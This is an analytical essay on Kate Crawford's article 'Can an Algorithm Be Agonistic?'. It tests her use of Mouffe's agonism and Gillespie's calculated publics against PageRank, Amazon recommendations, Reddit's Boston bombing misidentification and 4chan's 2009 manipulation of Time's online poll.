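# Kate Crawford's "Can an Algorithm Be Agonistic?" and the idea of calculated publics

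## Background: Mouffe's agonistic pluralism and Gillespie's calculated publics

In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (2016), Kate Crawford, a media scholar then at Microsoft Research, asked what kind of politics goes on around the algorithms that rank search results, recommend books and pick out popular posts. The article combines two ideas in ten numbered scenes, some of them stories and some theory. The first is "agonistic pluralism", the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that democracy should give conflict a form in which opponents accept each other's right to contend, rather than try to end it by rational consensus. The second is the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie's idea of "calculated publics", groups that an algorithm assembles and presents to users as a public, such as the "customers like you" behind an online shop's recommendations.

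The article began as a reply to Gillespie. On 16 and 17 May 2013, New York University held a conference called Governing Algorithms. Speakers prepared by reading a "provocation piece", *Governing Algorithms*, in which Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) asked what exactly algorithms "do". Each main speaker answered it with a paper, to which two other scholars responded. Gillespie opened the first panel with *The Relevance of Algorithms*, which MIT Press published the following year in the collection *Media Technologies*. Crawford responded with ten vignettes. NYU Law's conference report mistakenly gives her question as whether an algorithm can be "agnostic" instead of "agonistic", which comes from the Greek *agōn*, a contest.

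The journal *Science, Technology & Human Values* turned the conference papers into a special issue. Crawford's article was available online by 19 October 2015, according to the conference's website (Governing Algorithms, 2015), and the print issue followed in January 2016. In his introduction to the issue, *Governing Algorithms*, the editor, Ziewitz (2016), described an "algorithmic drama" common in writing of the time. In the first act, algorithms appear as powerful actors that run search, markets and welfare. In the second, they prove impossible to understand, and readers take this obscurity as further proof of their power. Ziewitz placed Crawford among the contributors who resist this narrative, because she looks beyond the single algorithm to the spaces where people design it, use it and fight over it. She uses Mouffe's theory to describe these conflicts.

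### Mouffe on conflict and consensus

Mouffe starts by distinguishing "the political" from "politics". The political is the antagonism that she believes is present in every human society. Politics is the set of practices and institutions, such as parliaments, parties and voting systems, through which people try to impose some order on that antagonism. No institution gets rid of it, because in her view people form a "we" only by marking off a "they". A democracy can only draw the line between the two so that people on both sides are able to live under the same institutions.

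Mouffe distinguishes an enemy, whom we seek to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we do not question. She calls conflict between enemies antagonism and conflict between adversaries agonism, and she thinks the task of democratic politics is to turn the first into the second. She also warns against confusing adversaries with the competitors of liberal theory. Two firms bidding for a contract are competitors, since they want the same thing under rules that neither disputes. Adversaries disagree about what their society's principles mean and how to put them into practice, and Mouffe (1999), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, holds that rational discussion alone cannot settle this disagreement. She considers coming over to an adversary's side closer to a conversion, and compares it with Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists take up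 a new paradigm. Adversaries do sometimes compromise, but she regards compromises as pauses in a continuing confrontation.

Mouffe developed this position in opposition to deliberative democracy, the family of theories in which legitimate decisions come from fair and reasoned discussion. Deliberative theorists were reacting against an older "aggregative" model, which goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter and treats democracy as a method for adding up people's preferences through competitive elections. Mouffe agrees with them that this is too simple an account of politics, but she argues that they replaced an economic model with a moral one, and that both leave out conflict.

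Her main target is Jürgen Habermas. In his model, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion held under the right conditions. His follower Seyla Benhabib spelled out those conditions: all participants have the same chance to speak and to open debate, all may question the topic, and all may challenge the rules of the discussion and how others apply them. Habermas treats this "ideal speech situation" as something real discussions can approach but not fully reach. He attributes the shortfall to practical limits, chiefly that people never completely set aside their own interests.

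John Rawls seeks agreement differently. He accepts that citizens will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and philosophy, assigns those disagreements to the private realm, and looks for an "overlapping consensus" on justice in the public one. In a longer version of her essay, *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), Mouffe uses Habermas's and Rawls's criticisms of each other to reject both. Habermas objected that Rawls's idea of the "reasonable" person brings in the philosophical disputes Rawls wanted to avoid. Rawls objected that Habermas's supposedly pure procedure already contains views about what a good outcome is. Mouffe agrees with both objections and concludes that neither man managed to set apart an area where people's values would no longer clash.

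Mouffe argues that this is impossible, rather than merely difficult, partly by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people can follow a rule only if they already share many judgments and habits. For example, a rule that every speaker must give reasons works among people who roughly agree on what a reason is, but a person whose grievance does not take that form is at a disadvantage from the start. Mouffe borrows an illustration from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Rawls had written that people who express resentment must be prepared to show why an institution is unjust or how others have injured them. Cavell asks about people who have had no voice in the conversation from the start, such as Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whom the moral consensus around her silences. The shared way of life that makes a discussion possible therefore also limits who can take part in it, and Mouffe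 concludes that nobody could remove the limit without ending the discussion.

The other part concerns power. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau argued that every social order is one of several possible arrangements. It exists because some people were able to establish it, and in doing so they shaped the identities of the groups who live under it. Later the arrangement comes to look like plain fact. "Hegemony" is Mouffe and Laclau's word for the point at which power and apparent objectivity become hard to tell apart. An agreement that people reach within such an order keeps the order's exclusions and adds another, because closing a discussion means rejecting the other options. Mouffe therefore claims that every consensus is the "temporary result of a provisional hegemony" and always excludes someone or something.

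Mouffe does not conclude that all agreements are equally bad, or that a democracy could do without them. Since power will not go away, she asks which forms of it are compatible with democratic values. A group that presents its decision as the verdict of reason makes that decision harder to challenge. If the group admits that it made a choice, the losers know there is something to reopen. Her argument about what consensus can be is philosophical, and she does not test it against records of actual deliberation. Defenders of Habermas reply that an ideal can guide a discussion without ever being realized.

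### Three conditions for an agonistic conflict

Many conflicts are not agonistic. Mouffe never listed criteria for identifying those that are, but her 1999 essay implies three conditions for judging whether a particular dispute, online or offline, is agonistic.

The first is that the opponents treat each other as legitimate. They may want to defeat each other thoroughly, but they may not deny the other side's right to its position and to a place from which to argue for it. A campaign to drive a group out of public life does not meet this condition, however lively the exchange.

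The opponents must also share some democratic principles while disputing what these mean. Mouffe names liberty and equality, which a social democrat and a neoliberal both profess, though each thinks the other has badly misread them. She calls this a "conflictual consensus". It limits her pluralism, which readers who think she champions conflict for its own sake tend to miss. She explicitly says that a democracy has to exclude some confrontations from the public sphere. She asks only that it acknowledge the exclusion as a political decision and not present it as a requirement of morality or reason.

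The last condition is a choice between real alternatives, which means that people can gather around clearly different positions and that their choice among them has consequences. Mouffe presents this as something a pluralist democracy needs in order to survive, not as part of what makes two people adversaries. It concerns what institutions offer, while the other two conditions concern how opponents regard each other. She insists on it partly because she worries about the extreme right. When the established parties stop offering distinct programmes, she argues, political passion attaches to ethnic, religious or moral identities on which nobody will bargain, and adversaries become enemies again. Crawford quotes the passage on real alternatives and calls it Mouffe's strongest argument for why agonism matters.

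Mouffe's conditions for agonism are stricter than those of some other theorists who use the term. In a note to the 2000 version, she separates herself from William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, whose accounts, she says, leave open the possibility that politics and ethics could one day coincide. She holds that the underlying antagonism can be tamed but never disappears. Crawford cites both Mouffe and Connolly and does not dwell on the difference.

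### Gillespie on calculated publics

Gillespie writes about what he calls public relevance algorithms, which select the information that counts as most relevant to people. Search engines, trending lists, news feeds and recommendation systems all use them. He offers his chapter as a "conceptual map" for studying such systems, and he urges researchers to look for the "warm human and institutional choices" behind them. The first of the map's six parts is the choice of what goes into a database, and the last is calculated publics. The parts in between include the way a provider defines relevance and the habits that users develop to suit the ranking.

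The term "calculated publics" contrasts with "networked publics", which danah boyd and other social media researchers had used for the groups that users form through these services, within limits set by the technology. The regulars on a discussion board are a networked public, and so are the people who organise a protest under a shared hashtag. They have sought each other out, can talk to each other, and have some idea of who else is there. Gillespie observed that the same services also describe to their users publics that no user has put together. In a line that Crawford quotes, he writes that algorithms "also traffic in calculated publics that they themselves produce". A calculated public may overlap with the group a user was looking for, approximate it, or have nothing to do with it.

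Gillespie's clearest example is a Facebook privacy setting that let users show a post to "friends of friends". These people had never assembled as a group, though the phrase makes them sound like one, and most of them do not know each other. They become an audience when a user picks the setting, and only Facebook knows exactly who they are.

With Trends, a list of topics, Twitter went a step further and claimed to show what a public was thinking about at a given moment. An opinion pollster, by comparison, draws a sample to represent a named population and asks each person the same question. Readers can usually find out how many people took part and what the question was, and a rival firm can repeat the poll. Trends drew on whoever happened to be posting, and none of them were answering a question. Twitter's staff decided how much a sudden surge should count against steady interest, and the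 company did not publish the formula. It also had a commercial interest in a list that kept people reading. Polls shape the opinion they report too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a sceptical reader has far more information for judging a poll.

Gillespie's most ambitious point, drawn from examples like these, is that such representations can help create the publics they are supposed to measure. This is true almost by definition of "friends of friends", since that audience did not exist before the setting created it. With Trends, the system counts traces of what people have posted and displays a topic as popular. Users who see it take it as news of what others care about, and some of them join in. Eventually a real crowd forms around the topic, partly because of the list. Gillespie raises this effect as a question for research and does not measure it, which is reasonable for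 a conceptual map. The Trends example therefore shows how a list could create a public, but not how often this happens.

Gillespie also asks who gains from a given picture of the public and whom it leaves out. This brings him close to Mouffe, who holds that every settled "we" excludes someone. But a calculated public fits her idea of a "we" poorly. Her collective identities depend on passion and identification, and people know which side they are on and whom they oppose. The friends of a Facebook user's friends have no such attachment, and many will never learn that they belonged to the group. They can hardly take a position within it or dispute how the company drew its boundary.

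## The argument of the article, premise by premise

Three of the ten scenes are stories about platforms: a woman buys books on Amazon, Reddit users hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers, and members of the forum 4chan rig *Time* magazine's online poll. A fourth is an excerpt from Mouffe's 1998 interview with the magazine *Red Pepper*. The other six are short passages of theory, and Crawford spreads her argument across them. She argues that ranking algorithms choose between conflicting items and hide the choosing. People usually describe the politics of these algorithms as autocratic or deliberative, and she finds both descriptions inadequate. She thinks agonism fits better, provided one looks beyond the calculation to the designers, users, hackers and institutions around it.

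### Hidden choices

In the sixth scene, Crawford describes algorithms as "governing agents" that choose between competing and sometimes conflicting items. A search engine's user sees one order of results, but not the pages that lost out or the criteria that decided it. Crawford calls this governance, in a sense she takes from the sociologist Maurizio Lazzarato, who applies the word to techniques for directing people's conduct. For example, many readers start with the first result, although nobody orders them to click on it.

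Crawford borrows her general approach from Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner distinguished two claims about technology. The first is that a device's features can help somebody establish power, though people can still change those features. The second is that some technologies are political by nature, as Friedrich Engels believed of cotton-spinning machinery, which he thought more despotic than any capitalist. Winner thought each claim was true in some cases, and he recommended studying technical systems together with the concepts of political theory. Crawford follows this recommendation using Mouffe's concepts.

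A ranking clearly selects, since every list has a first item, but whether the selection is political in Mouffe's sense depends on what is being ranked. Two shops that both want to come first in a search for running shoes are competitors in her sense, not adversaries. A search for "abortion" is different because the order of results affects which of several opposed positions a reader sees first. Crawford does not separate these two kinds of search. She also writes that algorithms can be "antagonistic agents, at odds with each other", but two programs with different goals do not deny each other's legitimacy, as Mouffe's enemies do. These objections are inferences from Mouffe's categories, not published criticisms of the article. They limit the premise to rankings of contested matters, where it holds.

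### Autocracy, deliberation and PageRank

Crawford places the common descriptions of algorithms on a spectrum from autocracy to deliberative democracy. Her main example of how far readings can differ is PageRank, the formula on which Google built its search engine. PageRank scores a web page by the links that other pages make to it. In the version that Google's founders published in 1998, the score of a page A is

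PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of those pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page in effect divides its own score among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 10 and five links contributes 2 to each of them, before the multiplication by d. An obscure page with a score of 0.5 and a single link contributes 0.5.

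Crawford reports that the philosopher Barbara Cassin saw a deliberative democratic ethos in this method, because it draws on links of every kind and lets quality emerge from quantity. Lucas Introna, who writes on the ethics of information technology, considered it plutocratic. A page counts as important if other important pages link to it, so prominence goes to pages that already have it.

Anyone with a web page can add a link, but links carry very unequal weight, so Cassin and Introna each describe something real. But a link doesn't give a reason, so "deliberative" is an odd word for the process. In the PageRank formula, someone who links to an article to denounce it raises its score as much as an admirer would. PageRank looks more like the aggregative model of democracy, which adds up preferences. Crawford does not draw this comparison, and her spectrum has no place for it.

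She finds Introna's argument convincing but makes two replies. First, she observes that much of academia already works this way, since scholars gain standing when prominent scholars cite them. That is true, but it only shows that the pattern is older than Google. Second, she says Introna overlooks the people who game search engines, from paid consultants in search engine optimisation to individuals who want their own name to come first. Because of them, the formula alone does not determine the rankings. Yet a business that can pay consultants has a better chance of climbing than one that cannot, so some of this gaming strengthens the advantage that Introna described.

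Crawford argues only briefly against the word "autocratic". She writes that if we understand algorithms this way, we face serious problems when we wish to intervene in how they govern. That is a reason to want the description to be false, not evidence that it is. She also keeps using the word herself, counting Facebook among the "more opaque, autocratic systems" in the ninth scene. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) compared YouTube's decisions about removing videos to monarchy, the "rule of one". These statements are consistent if autocracy describes how companies decide now and agonism is what she wants instead. But Crawford offers agonism both as a "design ideal" for engineers and as a way of understanding existing algorithms, and it is often hard to tell which she means.

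Crawford objects that the deliberative reading assumes "an internet of equal agents, rational debate, and emerging consensus positions". The internet users know has trolls, bots, people who post about others without naming them, and people who link to a page only to mock it.

A follower of Habermas could answer that the theory does not assume this. Crawford takes her picture of deliberative democracy from Mouffe, and critics dispute whether that picture is fair. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, an article on systems that recommend news, reports that the media theorist Lincoln Dahlberg accused Mouffe in 2005 of reading Habermas too narrowly. Dahlberg argued that Habermas, read more generously, leaves room for contestation and for styles of speech that are not strictly rational. He conceded that the narrow reading has some basis in Habermas's personal dislike of emotional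 and aesthetic appeals in politics.

*Exclusions of the Public Sphere Conception* (Dahlberg 2013) collects the replies a sophisticated deliberative theorist could make. Anyone who defines democracy has to exclude something, such as coercion, and deliberative theorists say openly what they exclude. They know that money, time and culture give some speakers an advantage, and they use the ideal of equal discussion to expose this. Many of them also value civil disobedience and "counter-publics", separate arenas in which excluded groups develop their own arguments before challenging the dominant ones. Applied to Crawford, these replies mean that an internet full of trolls does not refute the deliberative ideal, because the ideal is a standard for judging discussion, not a description of how people behave. Her objection does hold against an engineer who designs a voting system assuming that its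 users are equal and sincere.

Dahlberg thinks that one part of the criticism survives. Deliberative theorists let the public dispute how a rule applies, and they regard their own norm as fallible, but they expect scholars, not the public concerned, to correct it by studying how people communicate. A platform that ranked comments by the quality of their reasoning would have the same problem, because someone at the company would first have to set a standard of good reasoning, and users whose comments ranked low would have had no say in it. With Mouffe's theory, those users can at least recognize the standard as a decision that they may oppose. But Dahlberg points out that theorists who, like Mouffe, hold that power is present in every norm invite doubt about how democratic their own position is.

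### Looking past the calculation

Crawford's first answer to the question in her title is close to no. She writes that it would be difficult to call many public relevance algorithms agonistic, because so much of their selection happens out of sight. She then turns to the people who design and use them. Engineers argue over design decisions, run tests and fail. Users try to work out the rules, and some enjoy beating the system. In the last scene, she names the troll, the artist and the hacker as "key players in an agonistic system".

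Crawford draws partly on Carl DiSalvo's book *Adversarial Design* (2012) to justify speaking of an agonistic system. Mouffe uses "adversary" for people, but DiSalvo applies "adversarial" to designed objects that make political conflict plain and give more people the means to take part in it. By his standard, an algorithm could itself be agonistic if its design exposed an otherwise hidden dispute. Crawford gives no example of a ranking algorithm that does this. She says a model of agonism should track shifts in power among programmers, programs and the wider network of people and institutions, not just the algorithm's design.

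This replaces the title question with the question of whether people struggle over algorithms, which is easy to answer because people struggle over most things that affect their income or reputation. Struggle alone does not make an arrangement agonistic. Smugglers and customs officers constantly try to outwit each other, but nobody thinks better of a border regime because of it. Mouffe's conditions are more demanding, since opponents must also respect each other as legitimate. Engineers in a meeting may do so, but the users whose posts they are ranking are not in the room. Trolls who try to drive someone off a site deny their target's right to be there. Crawford writes that an agonistic logic would offer a choice between "real alternatives", but a user who learns that people argued fiercely over a ranking still has only that one ranking.

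Crawford comes near a better test in a footnote on the political philosopher James Tully, who sees politics as a game whose players can discuss and amend the rules as they play. Someone who games a ranking exploits its rules, and the company may then change them, but it alone makes that decision. Most of the contests in the article would fail Tully's test, because they take place within the rules and give the players no say in making them. This objection is also an inference from the text, not a criticism from the literature.

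Changing the question has a good defence. With elections, we ask whether the whole institution lets opponents organise, campaign and win, not whether the formula for counting votes is agonistic. But the formula affects the answer, since a small party that has seats under proportional representation may have none under a winner-takes-all system. If the same is true of ranking, researchers studying an algorithm's surroundings cannot leave the calculation to the engineers. Crawford makes it tempting to do so by defining an algorithm, in the tenth scene, as "a narrow process of calculation" that follows instructions to produce an output.

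That is close to the textbook definition of an algorithm as a procedure for turning inputs into desired outputs. Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, argue that this definition makes political dispute harder because it takes the problem as given and hides the work of deciding what the right output is. Their example is a computer science laboratory that Jaton joined as an ethnographer in 2013. His colleagues wanted to write a program to detect which parts of a photograph stand out to a viewer. Before they could train or test it, they needed what they called a "ground truth", a database that pairs each photograph with the correct answer, and none existed for the problem as they understood it.

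So the team made its own database. It collected 800 images from the web and, on a budget of about 1,000 euros, paid some 300 online workers to mark what they noticed. The budget and the workers' patience limited what the team could ask of them. Jaton and a doctoral student then spent a month turning the marks into target images by hand. The team used part of the database to set up its program and the rest to test it, and the program outperformed competing published programs. Conference reviewers rejected the paper, objecting that the team had compared the programs only on its own new database, which gave its program an advantage.

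Jaton and Vinck's story, which they offer as an illustration, shows people making contestable choices inside what a textbook would call the algorithm. One academic image project cannot show how Google or Facebook work, but a ranking system needs similar choices. Somebody has to decide whether a click, a long read or an expert's rating counts as proof that a result was relevant, and the decision will help some kinds of publisher and hurt others. If such choices belong to the algorithm, Crawford can find a contest without looking outside it, so her definition concedes too much. This problem affects her advice to researchers less, because she sends them to the offices where people build these systems, and they would find the choices there.

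Jaton and Vinck disagree with her more directly about how much agonism there is. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, they describe how a new technology can disturb society, create a worried public, lead to open confrontation between allies and adversaries, and end in rules and procedures. They argue that the confrontation is missing for algorithms. Lawmakers have gone straight from public worry to impact assessments and other procedures, and it remains unclear who the adversaries are. Jaton and Vinck could accept Crawford's view that there are contests all around the algorithm and still reply that few of them have two clear sides.

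### A public record of disputes

Crawford's one practical proposal is that platforms such as YouTube and Facebook give disputed content something like Wikipedia's "view history" page, which keeps every past version of an article, and its "talk" page, where editors argue about it. Users could then read the argument about a video even after the company had deleted it.

Crawford had worked out the idea with Gillespie in their article on the flag, the button with which users report offensive material. The article begins with a picture of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, which Facebook removed after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Critics pointed out that straight kisses stayed up, and Facebook restored the picture and apologised. The flags had recorded almost none of this dispute. On the video service Vine, users flagged a video with a single click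 and could not give a reason. YouTube offered menus and a text box, but users could not see what others had written. No site let users flag material as troubling but still worth keeping.

Crawford and Gillespie suspect that this vagueness suits the companies. A company can cite flags as the voice of its community when it removes a video, and explain them away when it prefers to keep one. Organised groups benefit too. From 2007 a group of bloggers ran "Operation Smackdown", which gave supporters step-by-step instructions for flagging pro-Muslim videos on YouTube as promoting terrorism, though each flag looked like one person's complaint. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media posts, found that platforms still often design flags without adequately considering the needs of those who rely on them.

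Crawford and Gillespie propose a discussion page where users could make objections and counter-objections, withdraw a complaint, and read why the company had rejected earlier ones. They contrast Wikipedia with the Tribunal, a system in which players of the game *League of Legends* judged each other's conduct. The Tribunal gave players points for voting with the majority and could take the vote away from those who consistently voted against it. When a Wikipedia editor loses an argument, it stays on the page for the next editor to take up. Crawford and Gillespie consider this agonistic, although Wikipedia's policy is that editors make decisions by consensus. They also acknowledge that Wikipedia was losing contributors, that its administrators were disproportionately men, and that its quality controls worked against newcomers.

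The proposal suits content removal better than ranking. Removing an item is a single decision, which people can argue about on a page. A ranking orders millions of items, may differ for each user and change by the hour, and has no obvious place for people to argue about it. Most of the hidden choices in Crawford's first premise would therefore stay hidden.

Open discussion also suits some disputes over removal better than others. In 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned for a woman to appear on British banknotes, received a flood of rape threats on Twitter. A public page on which her attackers could defend their messages would have given them another place to attack her. Mouffe's theory supports excluding such people as an openly political decision. Crawford and Gillespie are more timid than Mouffe here. They hope a visible record would help avoid the appearance that one perspective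 has simply won, whereas Mouffe thinks one side usually has won for the time being, and an honest record would show that.

Crawford prefers this kind of record to calls for algorithmic transparency, which she thinks "seem doomed to fail". She argues that companies like Facebook and Twitter will not reveal how their algorithms work because they fear losing their competitive edge and helping users to game the system. She also cites a paradox from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's article on online privacy, that people are unlikely to read, let alone understand, an account complete enough to cover every condition and exception. Crawford returned to the limitations of transparency as an ideal the same year in *Seeing without knowing*, written with Mike Ananny.

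Crawford's prediction about the companies was partly wrong. In March 2023 Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, published much of the code that selects posts for its main feed. It held back the training data and the trained models, so outsiders could see what kinds of signals the system used but not why a particular post had reached a particular person. Nissenbaum's paradox applies to ordinary users, few of whom will read source code, but less to researchers, journalists and regulators, who can read it on their behalf. Crawford notes that Reddit had already published part of its ranking method and that users liked knowing the rules.

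The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires a kind of transparency that does not depend on code. A platform that removes a post must give the person who posted it a statement of reasons, including the rule it relied on and whether it used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. This addresses Crawford's complaint that content just disappears, at least for the person who posted it. That person can also appeal to the platform, but other users get no page on which to object. Researchers can count the removals in the database, but they cannot look up the removed posts there or read an argument about whether a post should have stayed up.

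## Three cases tested: Amazon, Reddit and the Time 100 poll

Crawford uses her three cases to show how much struggle goes on around a ranking, but she does not test them against Mouffe's conditions for agonism: mutual legitimacy, shared but disputed democratic principles, and a choice between real alternatives. None meets all three conditions, though the Reddit case, in which users argued over a bombing suspect, comes closest.

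### Amazon's other customers

A woman who is about to attend the Governing Algorithms conference orders *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, a collection edited by the media historian Lisa Gitelman. Amazon tells her that customers who bought it also bought a history of spam, a book on the new brain sciences and an ethnography of programmers. She wonders who these people are and what unites them. Amazon doesn't say, and Crawford thinks even its senior developers may be unable to explain exactly how the system produced this group. The woman learns only that people frequently buy the books together, which Crawford calls "a consensus".

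Amazon does not disclose its exact method, but an invented example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose 1,000 customers have bought book A. Book B has 400 buyers, of whom 200 also bought A. Book C has 10,000 buyers, of whom 300 also bought A. If the shop ranks books by raw overlap, C comes first, with 300 shared buyers to B's 200. But a bestseller shares buyers with almost everything, so the shop might prefer cosine similarity, which divides the overlap by the square root of the product of the two totals:

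B: 200 / √(1,000 × 400) = 0.316

C: 300 / √(1,000 × 10,000) = 0.095

B now ranks first, because half of its buyers also bought A, compared with 3 per cent of C's. The heading "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" would be true above either list. Somebody at the shop has to choose a measure, and the choice helps either the publishers of bestsellers or the publishers of specialist books. At least half of A's buyers bought neither B nor C, and a shopper couldn't tell this from either list.

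The example supports Crawford's point that a contest lies behind the list, but "consensus" is the wrong word for the result. A consensus in Mouffe's sense settles a disagreement, at least for a while. Amazon's customers made separate purchases, and a purchase does not record whether the buyer liked the book. When the woman in Crawford's example searches for Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, Amazon recommends books by Eric Schmidt of Google and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, both of whom Morozov has publicly criticised. Some customers may have bought books from both sides to follow the argument, and others may have bought Morozov's book to find out what was wrong with it.

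Morozov, Schmidt and Kelly are the only people in the story who resemble Mouffe's adversaries. Amazon offers the reader a choice between opposed positions by putting their books together, but it does so by accident and doesn't mention that the authors disagree.

The other struggle in this scene is over sales. Publishers time their releases and coordinate purchases to get onto the *New York Times* bestseller list. On Amazon, authors have reviewed their own books under false names and attacked their rivals' books. Amazon's popularity list at first counted a free copy as a full sale, so publishers could climb it by giving books away. Later, according to Crawford, a free copy counted for about a tenth of a paid one. She concludes that book-buyers were a calculated public long before Amazon existed, which corrects the idea that algorithms invented such publics. But the publishers all want a higher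 place on the list, which makes them competitors in Mouffe's terms. The customers the list is supposed to describe take no part in the struggle, and a shopper who dislikes the ranking cannot choose another.

### Reddit and the wrong suspect

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. Users of Reddit, a site whose members vote posts up or down, opened a forum called findbostonbombers and searched photographs of the crowd for suspects. On the evening of 18 April, the FBI published pictures of two men. Some people thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University who had been missing for a month. Hundreds of Reddit users voted for this theory, and news organisations soon repeated his name. Tripathi had nothing to do with the bombing. His body was found on 23 April, and his family then learned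 that he had died weeks before the attack.

Crawford argues that anyone who looked only at the votes would think "everyone" on Reddit had agreed. The surviving comments show users arguing. One user boasted that the thread would go down in history, and another replied that it would be remembered as one of Reddit's biggest witch hunts. Some worried about what Tripathi's family was going through. Many users later deleted their comments, and Crawford interprets the gaps as traces of shame.

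A vote total can hide a quarrel like this. A net score is the number of votes for a post minus the number against. A post with 1,050 votes for and 950 against has a net score of 100, and so does a post with 105 for and 5 against, although voters split almost evenly on the first and nearly all favored the second. A third post with 300 votes for and 100 against would score 200, above both, even though a quarter of its voters opposed it. The votes also may not measure agreement, because under Reddit's etiquette, which Reagle quotes in *Reddit’s degradations and delights*, users are supposed to judge a contribution's quality and not whether they share its opinion.

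Votes can also bring dissent to the top. Before Reddit's voting system promoted the Tripathi theory, it promoted a warning against accusing the wrong person. On 17 April, the day before the FBI released its pictures, *Can Reddit Solve the Boston Bombing* (Ross, 2013) described a spreadsheet in which users had listed five suspects, three of them labelled "ethnic". It also reported that the most popular post in the forum was headed "Does Anyone Remember Richard Jewell?", after the security guard whom investigators and the press wrongly suspected of bombing the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. Most of those who replied agreed that they should pass their findings to the authorities and not try to name anyone. A moderator then posted a list of rules, including a ban on personal information.

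Crawford's audience figures need correcting. She writes that 272,000 people were reading Reddit at the peak, with 85,000 following the bombings forum. BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"* takes the same numbers from a post by Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, but places the 85,000 in Reddit's general news forum and the peak on the night of 19 April, when police captured the surviving bomber, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. By then the Tripathi theory had been discredited for most of a day. Martin also told BuzzFeed News that the main thread naming Tripathi was not in findbostonbombers. The figures therefore show how many people followed the capture on Reddit, not how many saw the accusation.

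Crawford attributes the accusation's spread to Reddit's voting, retweets that sent people to the site and outside attention. The best evidence on timing suggests that Twitter mattered most. For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets on the bombing and hand-sorted those mentioning Tripathi. A former classmate of his tweeted about the resemblance at 7.39 p.m. on 18 April, shortly before the Reddit thread took it up. For the next six hours the rumour grew slowly, at one to three tweets a minute. At about 2.43 a.m., a Twitter user announced that Boston police had named Tripathi on their radio. Within twenty minutes, the rate of false tweets rose from 40 to 4,690 every ten minutes.

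The police had said no such thing, as WWNO's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* (2013) later reported. But the claim was convincing enough that Hern's *When crowdsourcing goes wrong* (2013), an article criticising Reddit, repeated it the same day. A guess that had drawn a thread full of objections now looked like official information and spread without them. Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the rumour and 4,485 that corrected it, or about five to one. The ratio was much worse, at 44 to one, for a false story about a girl killed while running the marathon. Corrections had begun to overtake the Tripathi rumour even before the FBI named the real suspects, shortly before seven that morning. Gaps in the data make the end of the rumour hard to follow, but they don't affect the sudden jump in the night.

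The mistake hurt Tripathi's family. His sister Sangeeta told WGBH (2013) that she received 58 calls from the media between 3 and 4.11 a.m., and news trucks came to the family's home. On 22 April Martin publicly apologised for activity that had "fueled online witch hunts and dangerous speculation".

Part of this episode looks agonistic. Users who wanted to hunt for the bombers and users who feared accusing the innocent could argue in the same thread, and both could appeal to justice. Users also had two clear positions to vote for. Mouffe expects lasting disagreement on questions like whether the public should name suspects at all. The forum's moderators answered that question with rules, and Martin said that they, not Reddit's staff, eventually closed the forum to outsiders.

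But the Reddit users in the Tripathi thread were debating whether he had planted a bomb, and evidence settled that question within hours. Mouffe's theory is about disagreements that evidence cannot settle, so it is little help in judging whether the users reasoned well. It is more useful for noticing who is missing from an argument, even one open to everyone who takes part. The users debated Tripathi's guilt without him, though he had the most at stake, and his relatives had to defend him while answering the phone in the middle of the night.

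### 4chan and the Time 100 poll

In spring 2009, *Time* magazine asked website visitors to rate candidates for its annual list of the world's most influential people. One candidate was Christopher Poole, known as "moot", the 21-year-old founder of the anonymous forum 4chan. Forum members decided to make him win. *Inside the precision hack* (2009) explains how they did it, in a Music Machinery blog post based on an interview with one of them.

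At first anybody could vote by opening a web address that contained a candidate's number and a rating. Members wrote "autovoters", programs that did this repeatedly. They also planted links on other forums so that fans of a rival candidate, the singer Rain, would vote for Poole without knowing it. Because the site didn't check that ratings fell between 1 and 100, Poole's average at one point reached 300 per cent while his rivals' fell far below zero. *Time* deleted millions of his votes and began to require a code with each vote. A member found the secret word used to generate the code in the site's voting software.

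*Time* also blocked any internet address that voted for the same candidate more than once in 13 seconds. The members' programs used the waiting time to give low ratings to Poole's rivals, so the limit hardly hindered them. One organiser then found that the site never blocked him, though he could only guess why, and he could cast about 5,000 votes a minute. He used two short programs to arrange the top 21 candidates so that their initials spelled "marblecake also the game". Marblecake was a chatroom connected with the campaign against Scientology by Anonymous, a loose network of activists and pranksters that grew out of 4chan.

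The message was already in place when Music Machinery published its post on 15 April. *Time* then introduced a CAPTCHA, a test that makes voters type distorted words to prove they are human, and this nearly destroyed the message. Crawford puts the CAPTCHA before the message. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), the autovoters stopped at once and the letters drifted out of order. The group tried to break the CAPTCHA with software and failed. About a dozen people, with some help from the forum, then entered roughly 200,000 votes by hand, some of them working for more than 40 hours. They avoided having to cast tens of thousands more by working out that *Time* ranked candidates by their rounded average ratings and broke ties by number of votes. The message was complete again when *Time* published the result on 27 April and declared Poole the winner.

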